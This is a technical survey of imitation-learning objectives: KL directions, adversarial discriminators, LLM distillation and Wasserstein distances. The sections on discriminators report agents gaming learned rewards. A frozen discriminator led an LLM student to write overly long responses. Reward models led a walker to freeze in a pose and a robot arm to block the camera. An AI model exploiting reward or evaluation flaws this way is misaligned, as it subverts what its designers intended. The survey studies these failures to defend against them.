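FAIRL nevertheless trains well in their experiments. One likely reason is that its reward rises with resemblance when h is below −1. h is mostly in that range when the classifier can easily tell the agent from the demonstrator.

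AIRL's discriminator contains the agent's policy, so the reward changes as the policy updates. Arenz and Neumann say this setup fits no known adversarial scheme, but they prove that each update still improves an upper bound on the reverse KL. Any policy that does better on AIRL's objective is therefore also closer to the demonstrator in reverse KL. This holds even for large updates, provided the discriminator is optimal.

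### Around the tree or into it

Forward KL is *mode-covering* and reverse KL is *mode-seeking*. A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one of two popular routes. Ke and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of their racing-driver example in which the demonstrator passes a tree equally often on either side. The agent's steering follows a single bell curve of fixed width.

Suppose the demonstrator passes on average 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right of the tree's center, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m on each side. The agent's position has the same standard deviation but only one mean.

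| Agent aims | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at the tree | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 m to one side | 10.4 | 0.7 |

Forward KL averages over the demonstrator's behavior. It penalizes an agent that always goes left for the half of the demonstrator's runs that go right, because the agent gives that route almost no probability. An agent that aims at the tree gives both routes a little probability, and forward KL has no separate penalty for the crashes. Reverse KL averages over the agent's behavior. It penalizes the crashes heavily because the demonstrator almost never steers at the tree, while ignoring one route adds only log 2 to the divergence.

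Ke and colleagues therefore see reverse KL as the objective that makes the agent fail safely. An agent that always goes left is less varied than the demonstrator, but it does only what the demonstrator has been seen doing. Arenz and Neumann make the same argument for reverse KL.

The argument depends on the modes being alternatives. An agent that goes left around a tree doesn't need to go right, but one that visits A and B still has to visit C and D. Reverse KL is log 2 in both cases, since each agent does half of what the demonstrator does and nothing else. The ratio doesn't show whether dropping the other half is harmless, because that depends on the task.

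Ke and colleagues tested their claim on two problems small enough for exact calculation. The first has a single state and three actions, a, b and c. The demonstrator picks a or b with equal probability and never c. The agent can use one of three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture that picks a and b 28% of the time each and c the other 44%. The definitions give these scores:

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
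|---|---|---|---|
| Always a, or always b | ∞ | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| Mixture | 0.580 | ∞ | 0.184 |

Only reverse KL selects a policy that avoids c, which matches the reported result. Forward KL would still select the mixture even if the mixture picked c 98% of the time, because any finite score is better than an infinite one. Jensen-Shannon selects the mixture whenever it picks c less than half the time.

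The other problem is a 3 × 3 grid with an undesirable square in the center. The demonstrator goes around it on either side, and random errors disturb both the choice of action and its effect. Ke and colleagues listed every policy in the agent's class, computed each one's occupancy measure exactly, and picked the one with the smallest divergence. The best policy took one of the two routes under reverse KL, but went up between them under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon. When they trained policies by gradient steps, again only the reverse KL policy settled on a single route.

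These experiments confirm the mechanism in problems designed so that the agent couldn't copy the demonstrator. They don't show how often something dangerous lies between two good routes in larger tasks.

### Evidence from simulated bodies

Ke and colleagues also compared reverse KL with GAIL on six simulated control tasks. Reverse KL scored higher on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the two scored similarly on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. However, both methods kept getting stuck when they learned from the imitation reward alone, so the researchers mixed in the task's true reward with a weight of 20%. The scores therefore don't show how well either imitation reward works on its own.

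Ghasemipour and colleagues found little support for reverse KL. They trained each method on 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step, and scored the results by the true reward. With four demonstrations, the averages over three training runs were:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL (reverse KL) | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
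| FAIRL (forward KL) | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

Cloning and FAIRL both use the forward KL, yet FAIRL scored 80 times as high on Ant. This is the paper's main evidence for the view that matching the demonstrator's states matters more than the direction of the divergence. FAIRL also beat AIRL on Ant by a wider margin, 5,525 to 4,598, when the agents sampled their actions instead of taking the most likely one. If covering the demonstrator's behavior made an agent's actions less accurate, one would expect the damage to show when it samples.

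The gap between AIRL and FAIRL is weak evidence that one is better, though, because the researchers say either method can beat the other with enough tuning. On Ant, AIRL did well over a wider range of settings, which helps a designer who can't run a long search. This study also used the true reward, since the researchers chose which version of each policy to keep by its return on ten test episodes.

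Neither study can settle whether reverse KL is safer, because the demonstrators in both were programs with a single way of doing the task. With only one mode, there were no gaps between modes where a mode-covering agent could go wrong. Ghasemipour and colleagues also gave the agent the same network architecture as the demonstrator, so it could in principle match the demonstrator exactly, and all the divergences agree at an exact match. Total reward, the quantity measured, can also stay high while an agent occasionally does something no demonstrator would. The researchers say that their results neither support nor refute the mode-seeking hypothesis, and that a test would need demonstrators with several modes.

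### Why recordings can't certify a finite reverse KL

Someone who chooses reverse KL for its infinite penalty can't confirm from recordings that a trained agent has avoided it.

Suppose one demonstrator never falls into X and another falls once in a million steps. If a designer records 10,000 steps of the second, there is a 99% chance that the recording contains no fall and looks just like a recording of the first. But the drop agent's reverse KL is infinite against the first demonstrator and about 0.08 against the second. The designer cannot determine from such a recording which figure is right, so the only upper bound certain to hold is infinity. Ke and colleagues make this point for reverse KL in general and call such a bound vacuous.

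Lower bounds exist but are hard to make accurate. The best T for reverse KL is −Q/P, which is unbounded where the demonstrator rarely goes. Ke and colleagues warn that estimating it may take exponentially many samples. The forward KL between trajectories is easier to estimate because the designer can read the agent's action probabilities. The behavior-cloning loss, summed over a run, estimates it up to a constant that depends only on the demonstrator.

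To bound the reverse KL for a variant of their method in which the demonstrator labels the agent's states, Ke and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes every action in every state with at least some probability c. Part of the bound grows in proportion to 1/c. The assumption also excludes the demonstrator that a safety-minded designer cares about most, one who never drives off the road. As practical alternatives, they suggest adding random noise to both behaviors, so that neither has a probability of exactly zero anywhere, or directly penalizing known dangers, such as hitting obstacles.

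Working systems also cap the penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues limited the classifier's logit to between −10 and 10, so an AIRL agent could not be penalized by more than 10 on any single step. With this cap, the drop agent's reverse KL on the square would be about 0.09 instead of infinite. The shuttling agent's reverse KL, measured on states, would still be 0.69, so the cap would reverse the ranking of the two agents.

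Even without a cap, the penalty is severe only at exactly zero, because it grows slowly, with the logarithm of the ratio. The drop agent would score as badly as the shuttling agent only if the demonstrator's share of time at X were below about 3 × 10⁻³³.

### Forward and reverse KL in language models

Language models allow a cleaner comparison because the demonstrator's probabilities are known. *Distillation* trains one language model (the student, or agent) to imitate another (the teacher, or demonstrator). Both write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and give every possible next token a probability above zero, so each KL is finite. The designer can look up both models' probabilities and compute each KL at every token.

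For single tokens, a designer can combine either direction of KL with training text written by either the teacher or the student. Direction and training text are easy to confuse because, over whole texts, forward KL averages over the teacher's writing and reverse KL over the student's, as in the earlier comparison of trajectories. Training on the student's own writing is called *on-policy* distillation.

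Recent comparisons disagree about which direction of KL is better. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) distilled a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher into a 546-million-parameter student and recommends forward KL because it gave the student a lower loss on real text. That loss is the average of −log Q over the data, which is a forward measure, so the test favored forward KL. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that recent methods often report better results with reverse KL, and argues that the usual explanation about modes doesn't fully account for them.

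In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions on text the student generated. They distilled Qwen3-8B into the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems and sampled eight answers to each test question.

| Study | Measure | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Distillation Scaling Laws* | Loss on text (lower is better) | 2.42 | 2.70 |
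| Jin and colleagues | MATH500, % correct | 67.20 | 67.76 |
| Jin and colleagues | AMC23, % correct | 38.44 | 39.06 |
| Jin and colleagues | AIME24, % correct | 9.17 | 8.33 |
| Jin and colleagues | AIME25, % correct | 5.00 | 6.25 |

Jin and colleagues read this as a general advantage for reverse KL, but the advantage is slight. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so the differences there are two or three answers out of 240.

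The effect on variety is much larger. *Entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. On competition problems, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had high entropy, compared with 6.8% for the student trained with reverse KL. These tokens often mark points where a solution could go several ways. A toy version with 80 options suggests that reverse KL also trains poorly at such points, since the student's most likely option changed about 7 times during training when the teacher was confident and 84 times when it was uncertain.

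Jin and colleagues therefore kept reverse KL at every token and added forward KL where the teacher was uncertain. As a result, the share of problems that the student solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the student's size. Average accuracy rose less, by 1.0 to 1.8 points, as one would expect if the main benefit was more varied attempts.

Zucchet and Linderman distilled three Qwen3 teachers of different sizes into a student with 0.6 billion parameters. They separately varied the direction of the KL divergence and whether the training text came from the teacher or the student. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every setting, though each setting had only one training run. Switching the source of the text had an effect only a third to a half as large as switching the KL direction.

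For forward KL they also prove an exact result:

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL

on average over the training text, once training has converged. The proof rests on the last step of a language model, which turns a score for each token into probabilities. At the optimum, scaling all the scores up or down slightly can't improve the loss. This forces the average score to be the same under the teacher's probabilities as under the student's. The student's loss on the teacher's tokens then equals its own entropy, and that loss is always the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. So a student that can't match its teacher ends up less certain than the teacher, and the size of the mismatch fixes by how much. Ordinary training on text is a special case in which the data take the teacher's place. Zucchet and Linderman checked it on the OLMo 2 models and found close agreement.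 They conclude that such models tend to leak probability onto text outside the data, rather than becoming overconfident about likely text. The drop agent's time at X is a leak of this kind.

Reverse KL has no matching guarantee. In a small artificial model, Zucchet and Linderman found that it lowered entropy only while the student could follow the teacher fairly well. It raised entropy when there were too many contexts to learn or the teacher's probabilities were too spread out. "Mode-seeking" is therefore a tendency that depends on the task. On average, the language models in their experiments never reached the point where this tendency reverses.

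A weighted version of Jensen-Shannon divergence can blend the two directions of KL divergence, but the result can be hard to control. Early in training, the artificial student model's entropy changed smoothly with the weight. At convergence, its entropy dropped abruptly at a certain weight, so a small adjustment could move the student from one kind of near-match to the other.

The narrowing does the most harm when it compounds. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra information about the task, such as feedback on its answer, which already makes the teacher less varied. Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on chemistry questions. Under reverse KL, each narrower student led to a narrower teacher, and entropy collapsed. An evenly weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence kept entropy stable, as long as the teacher changed slowly. Among the settings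 that avoided collapse, accuracy differed by only a few percentage points.

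## How do agents fool a trained discriminator?

In adversarial imitation learning, the agent's reward comes from a discriminator rather than from the divergence itself. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates how much more often the demonstrator does something than the agent does. If it overrates bad behavior, the agent can exploit the error. The agent also has nothing to learn from if the discriminator underrates good behavior, however close the agent comes to the demonstrator.

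### The training loop

The method is called adversarial because the discriminator and the agent have opposite objectives. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, use a typical loop:

1. The agent acts for one episode, and the program adds its state-action pairs to a store of past experience.
2. The program draws equal numbers of pairs from the store and from the demonstrations. It adjusts the discriminator so that D, the estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrator, rises on the demonstrated pairs and falls on the agent's.
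3. It draws pairs from the store again and computes their rewards from the latest D. The same pair can earn a different reward each time.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total discounted reward, and the loop starts again.

The store holds all the agent's past experience, so step 2 compares the demonstrator with a mix of every policy the agent has had. Reweighting the pairs would correct this, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that the loop works well without reweighting. Reusing old experience cut the practice the agent needed by a factor of ten on average.

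The link between classifiers and divergences depends on the assumptions that the discriminator is optimal, that data is unlimited, and that all episodes have the same length, which is the easiest to overlook.

### Rewards that pay for survival

When a robot falls over or reaches its goal, the episode ends and no more rewards arrive. To the learning algorithm, that is the same as a reward of zero at every later step. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the formula for turning D into a reward determines whether zero is attractive. (The name GAIL covers both of the first two formulas below. The previous section used log D.)

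| Reward | Sign | Value at an exact match | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | 0.69 | Prolonging the episode |
| log D | Never positive | −0.69 | Ending the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL | Either | 0 | Ending the episode early in training, when most rewards are negative |

Their example has a start, a middle and a goal. The demonstrator walks from the start to the middle and on to the goal. The agent turns back once at the middle, so it makes four moves instead of two. An optimal discriminator gives each move D = P/(P + Q), where P is the demonstrator's share of that move and Q is the agent's:

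| Move | P | Q | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0.69 |
| Middle to goal | ½ | ¼ | ⅔ | 1.10 |
| Middle to start | 0 | ¼ | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour earns 2.44, because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice and loses nothing by turning back.

Retraining the discriminator doesn't necessarily fix this. If the agent goes back and forth forever, only the demonstrator ever makes the final move, so the reward for that move should grow without limit until the agent learns to make it. But if the logit is capped at 10, as in the experiments by Ghasemipour and colleagues, the reward stops growing at 10. Finishing at once then earns 10.6, while never finishing earns 34.8. The agent can gain by making the episode longer because it maximizes a sum over time, whereas the divergence compares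 shares of time.

When the reward is log D, the agent gains by ending the episode early. With γ = 0.99, an agent that perfectly copies an endless walk receives −0.69 per step, for a discounted total of about −69. If the penalty per step is capped at 10, an agent that falls on its first step loses at most 10 in total, because the episode ends there.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed how strong the survival effect is on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. They replaced the discriminator with a constant, D = 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step whatever it did. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and beat behavior cloning. A good score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence of imitation.

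Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found the same bias in a larger study. In five of their ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to be better. On these tasks, the reward −log(1 − D) often did best and log D worst.

### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias with an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If the demonstrator also finishes early, the agent earns a reward for being in the absorbing state.

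Adding an absorbing state to the three-place example reverses the ranking of the two routes. If the discriminator weights every step by its discount, the direct route earns 70.0 and the detour 69.0. The detour earns less because it delays the agent's arrival in the state where the demonstrator spends almost all its time.

In the experiments, absorbing states had the largest effect on simulated robot-arm tasks where speed matters, such as reaching a block. With 600 human demonstrations and the reward −log(1 − D), the agent failed completely without absorbing states, while the full method, which includes them, learned quickly. Orsini and colleagues found that the advantage of −log(1 − D) on tasks with variable episode lengths disappeared once they added absorbing states.

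According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), adding absorbing states turns a task that ends into one that never does, and someone has to modify the environment to include them. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried adding the whole future reward of the absorbing state in a single step, using the formula for a geometric series, but training was much less stable. Another option is to give all episodes the same length. Chirra and colleagues did this for simulated robots but not for small arcade games, where it made performance significantly worse.

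### Discriminators that look at the wrong thing

A discriminator that works from camera images can use anything in the picture to tell the agent from the demonstrator. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) explains why this problem gets worse as the agent improves. Early on, the discriminator can recognize the agent by its clumsy movements. Once the agent moves like the demonstrator, only irrelevant differences remain, such as the lighting or the starting positions of objects, and training pushes the discriminator to rely on them. The agent often can't change these features, so it can't earn a better reward.

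One study trained simulated robot arms on 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block. Adding a blue and a green block, both irrelevant to the task, made standard GAIL fail. The discriminator had memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognize any new episode as the agent's.

A follow-up experiment tested this explanation. During training, the blocks started in positions taken from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the agent. The agent performed much better, even though the researchers still tested it from ordinary starting positions.

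TRAIL trains the discriminator to ignore irrelevant differences between the agent and the demonstrator. This requires examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. The first ten frames of each episode work well because neither the agent nor the demonstrator has done much yet. Whenever the discriminator tells the two sets of early frames apart with at least 50% accuracy, training reverses its objective on those frames, so the discriminator unlearns whatever cue it was using.

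TRAIL also restarts an episode when the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps most of the agent's successes out of the discriminator's training data, so success still distinguishes the demonstrator from the agent. The table gives the best average reward within 12 hours of training, out of a possible 200. GAIL had the same early restarts, and augmentation means random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness.

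| Method | Augmentation | One block | Two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | No | 115 | 5 |
| GAIL | Yes | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL | No | 165 | 10 |
| TRAIL | Yes | 155 | 180 |

With extra blocks, neither augmentation nor the early-frame constraint achieved much alone, but the agent solved the task when the two were combined. The constraint also requires the designer to find frames that contain no task behavior, which may be hard when irrelevant differences develop during the episode.

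Żołna and colleagues also tested the extreme case of a discriminator that is always right, giving a reward of 1 to every demonstrator frame and 0 to every agent frame. Agents learned nothing on the task with the extra blocks. On the one-block task, they still reached about half of TRAIL's reward, probably because the learning algorithm also trained on the demonstrations.

Irrelevant features can also mislead an agent able to change them. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the policy may then converge to states that don't correspond to any meaningful behavior.

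### Memorizing the demonstrations

With few demonstrations, a discriminator can learn to recognize the specific recordings. Testing it on demonstrations held back from training can reveal this. Żołna and colleagues did so with 25 held-back demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator scored the training demonstrations near 1 but soon scored the held-back ones below 0.5, classifying them as the agent's behavior. A reward based on these scores would penalize new behavior even if it came from the demonstrator.

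Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, measured the same decline on another simulated lifting task, with 50 demonstrations produced by a trained program. They attribute it to GAIL labeling everything the agent does as a negative example, even after the agent has learned to succeed. The discriminator then has to find some difference between the agent's successes and the demonstrated ones.

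Their alternative treats the agent's experience as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of it is successful, then for any loss

average over the agent's data = η · average over successes + (1 − η) · average over failures

The method uses the demonstrations in place of the agent's successes. It subtracts η times the demonstrations' average loss from the agent's average loss, where η is the share of successes in the agent's data. This leaves the failure term, so the discriminator can train on failures that nobody has labeled. A flexible network can push this estimate below zero, which is impossible for a real loss, so the method stops it from falling below a set limit.

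With η = 0.5, the new discriminator classified both the training and the held-out demonstrations as successes throughout training. The agent learned to lift almost as well as the demonstrator, and it learned faster than with a heavily regularized GAIL. On a harder stacking task, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The new method did far better on this task but fell short of the best possible performance.

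The designer has to guess η, and the true share changes as the agent improves. When η was too low, the discriminator classed everything as failure, and when it was too high, everything as success. With the changed labels, the discriminator also no longer estimates how closely the agent's behavior matches the demonstrator's distribution, so an agent that succeeds in an unusual way may lose no reward.

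### Discriminators that saturate

Suppose the demonstrator always walks along the same line. One agent walks 1 cm to the side of it and another 1 m. A perfect discriminator gives D = 0 to both, because the demonstrator never goes to either place. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 0 for both agents, and log D with a capped logit is −10 for both. Neither agent has any reason to move closer to the line.

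In practice, a neural network's output changes gradually, which leaves a slope for the agent to follow. A *gradient penalty* keeps the slope gentle by adding a term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · (‖∇ₓh(x)‖ − 1)²

Here ∇ₓh is the rate at which the logit h changes with the input x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the logit changes by about one unit per meter, the agent 1 m from the line scores about one unit lower than an agent on it, and the agent 1 cm away scores almost the same. The technique comes from the Wasserstein critic, discussed in the next section. Kostrikov and colleagues added it because a discriminator trained on stored experience overfits easily.

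*Spectral normalization* has a similar effect. It rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can't enlarge the difference between two inputs. Both techniques make the reward depend on distances between inputs, and those distances depend on the units the inputs are measured in. This may help explain why Orsini and colleagues found that rescaling the inputs often mattered much more than the choice of reward formula, and could either help or hurt.

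Żołna and colleagues found that spectral normalization improved GAIL slightly but didn't solve the problem of the extra blocks. A smooth discriminator can still rely on an irrelevant feature.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) also discuss saturation in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*. Their discriminator for robot control compares the fitting errors of two models, one of the demonstrator's data and one of the agent's. They warn that raw errors can push the discriminator's output, D, to exactly 0 or 1 and destabilize the reward, so they divide the errors by a temperature of 0.1. By their formula, however, this multiplies the errors by ten and makes D more extreme. An error gap of 1 gives D = 0.73 without the division and 0.99995 with it.

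A more convincing part of the method also trains the agent to imitate actions that the demonstrator model suggests in the states the agent visits, because the learned reward can be unreliable far from the demonstrations. Using the reward and the suggested actions together worked better than using either alone.

### Half a million agents

Most of these studies changed one or two things at a time. Orsini and colleagues instead trained more than 500,000 agents with random combinations of over 50 design choices, including four reward formulas and seven kinds of regularization. They used 11 demonstrations per task. They scored agents by true reward averaged over all of training, which favors agents that learn fast.

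Spectral normalization was the best regularizer overall, but the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse. Dropout and weight decay are standard techniques, but the researchers hadn't seen anyone use them in adversarial imitation. Regularization made little or no difference on the four easiest walking tasks, but it mattered on a simulated humanoid and on tasks with a five-fingered robot hand. FAIRL's reward did much worse than the others in the first round, probably because its exponential term can become very large.

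For two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, the researchers had demonstrations from both people and trained programs. The best choices differed:

| Choice | Demonstrations from programs | Demonstrations from people |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | AIRL | −log(1 − D) |
| Best input to the discriminator | Usually states and actions | States alone |
| Regularization | Less important | More important |
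| Discriminator network | Size matters less | Smaller works better |

Orsini and colleagues suspect that the agent could not match human behavior exactly here. People paused to think and decided for themselves when the task was finished, but the agent always had to act for 200 steps. AIRL's reward corresponds to the reverse KL divergence, which can be infinite, while the researchers associate −log(1 − D) with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite.

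The drop agent on the square shows how this tolerance could be a problem. With the logit capped at 10, a fall into X earns about 10 points less than a visit to C under AIRL, but only 0.7 less under −log(1 − D). Small departures from an exact match count half as much under −log(1 − D) as under AIRL, while a fall counts only about a fourteenth as much. The formula that worked best with people's demonstrations therefore does little to discourage rare accidents.

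The researchers acknowledge that two tasks are too few to establish a general rule. Some of the human hammering demonstrations were also probably failures. The result still weakens the evidence from the many studies that test imitation methods only on demonstrations generated by programs.

### A reward formula found by a language model

Chirra and colleagues searched for a better formula automatically. They started from four known formulas and repeatedly gave pairs of them, with their scores, to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote new candidates as code. Each candidate then trained an agent to play a simplified version of Space Invaders. Its score was the Wasserstein distance between the agent's runs and the demonstrator's. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

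r(h) = ½ · sigmoid(h) · (tanh(h) + 1)

where sigmoid(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), which is D itself. The method that uses this reward is called DAIL. The formula simplifies to sigmoid(h) · sigmoid(2h), a steep S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

| h | −log(1 − D) | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Chirra and colleagues found that values of h around −2 were typical of random behavior. At h = −2, the reward −log(1 − D) is still 18% of its value for an exact match, while DAIL's reward is less than 1% of its value for an exact match. They think DAIL's near-zero reward for random behavior makes it less noisy. The two halves of DAIL's formula, tested separately, both give near-random behavior more reward than DAIL does, and both performed worse.

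On the game used for the search, DAIL's Wasserstein distance was 20% lower than GAIL's, and its normalized score was 12.5% higher. It also clearly beat the older formulas on two games not used in the search. On simulated robots, its average was higher, but its median was slightly below AIRL's.

The evidence on stability is mixed. DAIL's policies became more decisive during training, much like those of an agent trained on the true reward. But when the researchers varied the discriminator's regularization on the three games, DAIL beat GAIL in only three of five cases.

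| Method | None | Weight decay | Entropy bonus | Spectral normalization | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| DAIL | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

GAIL performed best here without regularization, and worst with the regularizer that had performed best in the earlier study. The settings came from that study, which tuned them for robots. Advice about regularization for one kind of task may not apply to another.

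The search gave consistent results. A second run produced similar curves, and a search on another game ranked DAIL's formula among its top five. However, the formula doesn't correspond to any f-divergence, so there is no proof of what an agent that maximizes it will match. It is also always positive, and in the three-place example it gives the detour a reward of 1.01 and the direct route 0.78. DAIL therefore needs absorbing states or equal episode lengths as much as GAIL does.

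### Discriminators that train language models

Many companies sell access to a language model's text but not to its token probabilities. Someone imitating such a model can't compute a KL divergence at each token, but can train a discriminator on the text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with GPT-5-Chat as the demonstrator. The discriminator is a copy of the agent with an added output that gives each response a single score. For each prompt, it learns to score the demonstrator's response above the agent's.

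They also report a clear case of exploitation in an experiment where they trained the discriminator first and then froze it while the agent learned. After about 300 steps, the agent was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, very unlike the demonstrator's. The survival bonus can't explain this, because each response gets one score and the training compares it only with other responses to the same prompt. The frozen discriminator must have scored the longer responses higher.

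Xu and Denil saw similar behavior with reward models trained on scored examples and then held fixed. A simulated walker held a walking pose without moving, and a robot arm blocked the camera's view of the objects it was supposed to stack.

When Chi and colleagues kept training the discriminator alongside the agent, they saw no sign of exploitation. The agent's long responses would have become new negative examples, and length would have stopped increasing the reward. But their evidence is mainly about length, and they chose which version of each agent to report partly by whether its responses were an acceptable length. An agent could have exploited some less visible feature.

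The best agent, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on chat prompts, against 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat, as judged by another language model. The discriminator needed initial training to be useful. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter agent scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly below what ordinary training on the demonstrator's text achieved. Skipping the agent's own initial training lowered the score to 49.7, which the researchers attribute to the discriminator telling the agent's responses from the demonstrator's too easily.

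Continual retraining creates another weakness, because a discriminator retrained on only the agent's latest responses can forget earlier failures. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The new training data contain no invented facts, so the discriminator's score for them can rise, and the agent may start inventing facts again.

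Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with recent past responses. The discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below chance six times without the past responses and once with them. Accuracy below chance means that the discriminator scored the agent's responses higher than the demonstrator's more often than not. Quality, as judged by other language models, rose by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average with the past responses.

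Old responses also bias the reward. Suppose the demonstrator gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the agent has just reached the same proportions. If the stored responses are half A and half B, an equal blend of current and stored responses is 65% A and 35% B. A discriminator that compares the demonstrator with this blend gives A a reward 0.77 higher than B, which pushes the agent to give A more than 80% of the time. The bias fades as newer responses replace the old ones. Ma and colleagues prove that the blend gives a more accurate reward, but their proof assumes that the noise it removes outweighs this bias.

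A discriminator can also fail when the agent gets good at imitating the demonstrator. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a language model both to answer questions and to act as a critic that picks out the demonstrator's answers. The first version of the critic judged one answer at a time. As the agent approached the demonstrator's level, this critic could only guess, so its rewards became random and destabilized training.

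The final critic sees both answers and may declare a tie. Guessing between two equally good answers earns it 0.5 on average, so the reward for a tie is slightly higher, at 0.52 to 0.60 in the tests. On mathematics problems, a small model reached 41.3% accuracy with the full method, 38.6% without ties and 36.9% with the one-answer critic. The largest drop, to 35.4%, came from removing the store of past answers. Each figure has an error of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of ties is less certain than the benefits of the two-answer critic and the store.

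Mathematics offers a check on exploitation that chat doesn't, since a program can test whether an answer that satisfies the critic is also correct. Cai and colleagues compared their method with training on the output of such a program:

| Task | Training on demonstrations | Critic's reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

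Training on the critic's reward therefore helped the models solve more problems, not only write answers that look like the demonstrator's. The critic's reward came close to the correctness reward on the puzzles, where checking an answer is easy, but the gap was wider in mathematics, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts adversarial imitation to score parts of a solution as well as the whole, and uses the learned reward to locate errors.

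## What does a Wasserstein distance count as close?

A Wasserstein distance measures how far one behavior would have to move to become another. Unlike a perfect discriminator, it can score an agent walking 1 cm beside the demonstrator's path as a hundred times closer than one walking 1 m beside it. The designer chooses the *ground cost*, which defines how far apart any two states are.

### Moving one behavior onto another

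Picture the agent's occupancy measure Q as heaps of earth, one at each state it visits, and the demonstrator's occupancy measure P as holes with the same total volume. A *coupling* is a plan for filling the holes. It is a table Γ in which Γ(x, y) is the amount of earth that goes from the agent's state x to the demonstrator's state y. Row x adds up to Q(x), so no earth remains, and column y adds up to P(y), so every hole is exactly full. If c(x, y) is the ground cost, the Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

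W(P, Q) = min over Γ of Σ Γ(x, y) · c(x, y)

When c is a distance in meters, W is the average distance that the earth travels, called the 1-Wasserstein distance. The 2-Wasserstein distance squares each c and takes the square root of the total.

The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why the Wasserstein distance helps when two behaviors don't overlap. If the demonstrator is always at one point and the agent always at another, the KL divergence is infinite however close the points are. The Wasserstein distance is the distance between the points, so it shrinks as they get closer.

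Two special cases show how much the Wasserstein distance depends on the ground cost. If the ground cost is 1 for every pair of different states, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance. If the ground cost depends only on the agent's state, every transport plan has the same total cost, so the matching has no effect. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) uses the second case to show that its Wasserstein method includes an older f-divergence method, SMODICE.

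If c is a true distance, there is an equivalent definition, the *dual*. It replaces the plan with a *critic* f, a function that gives each state a score:

W(P, Q) = max over f of [average of f over the demonstrator − average of f over the agent]

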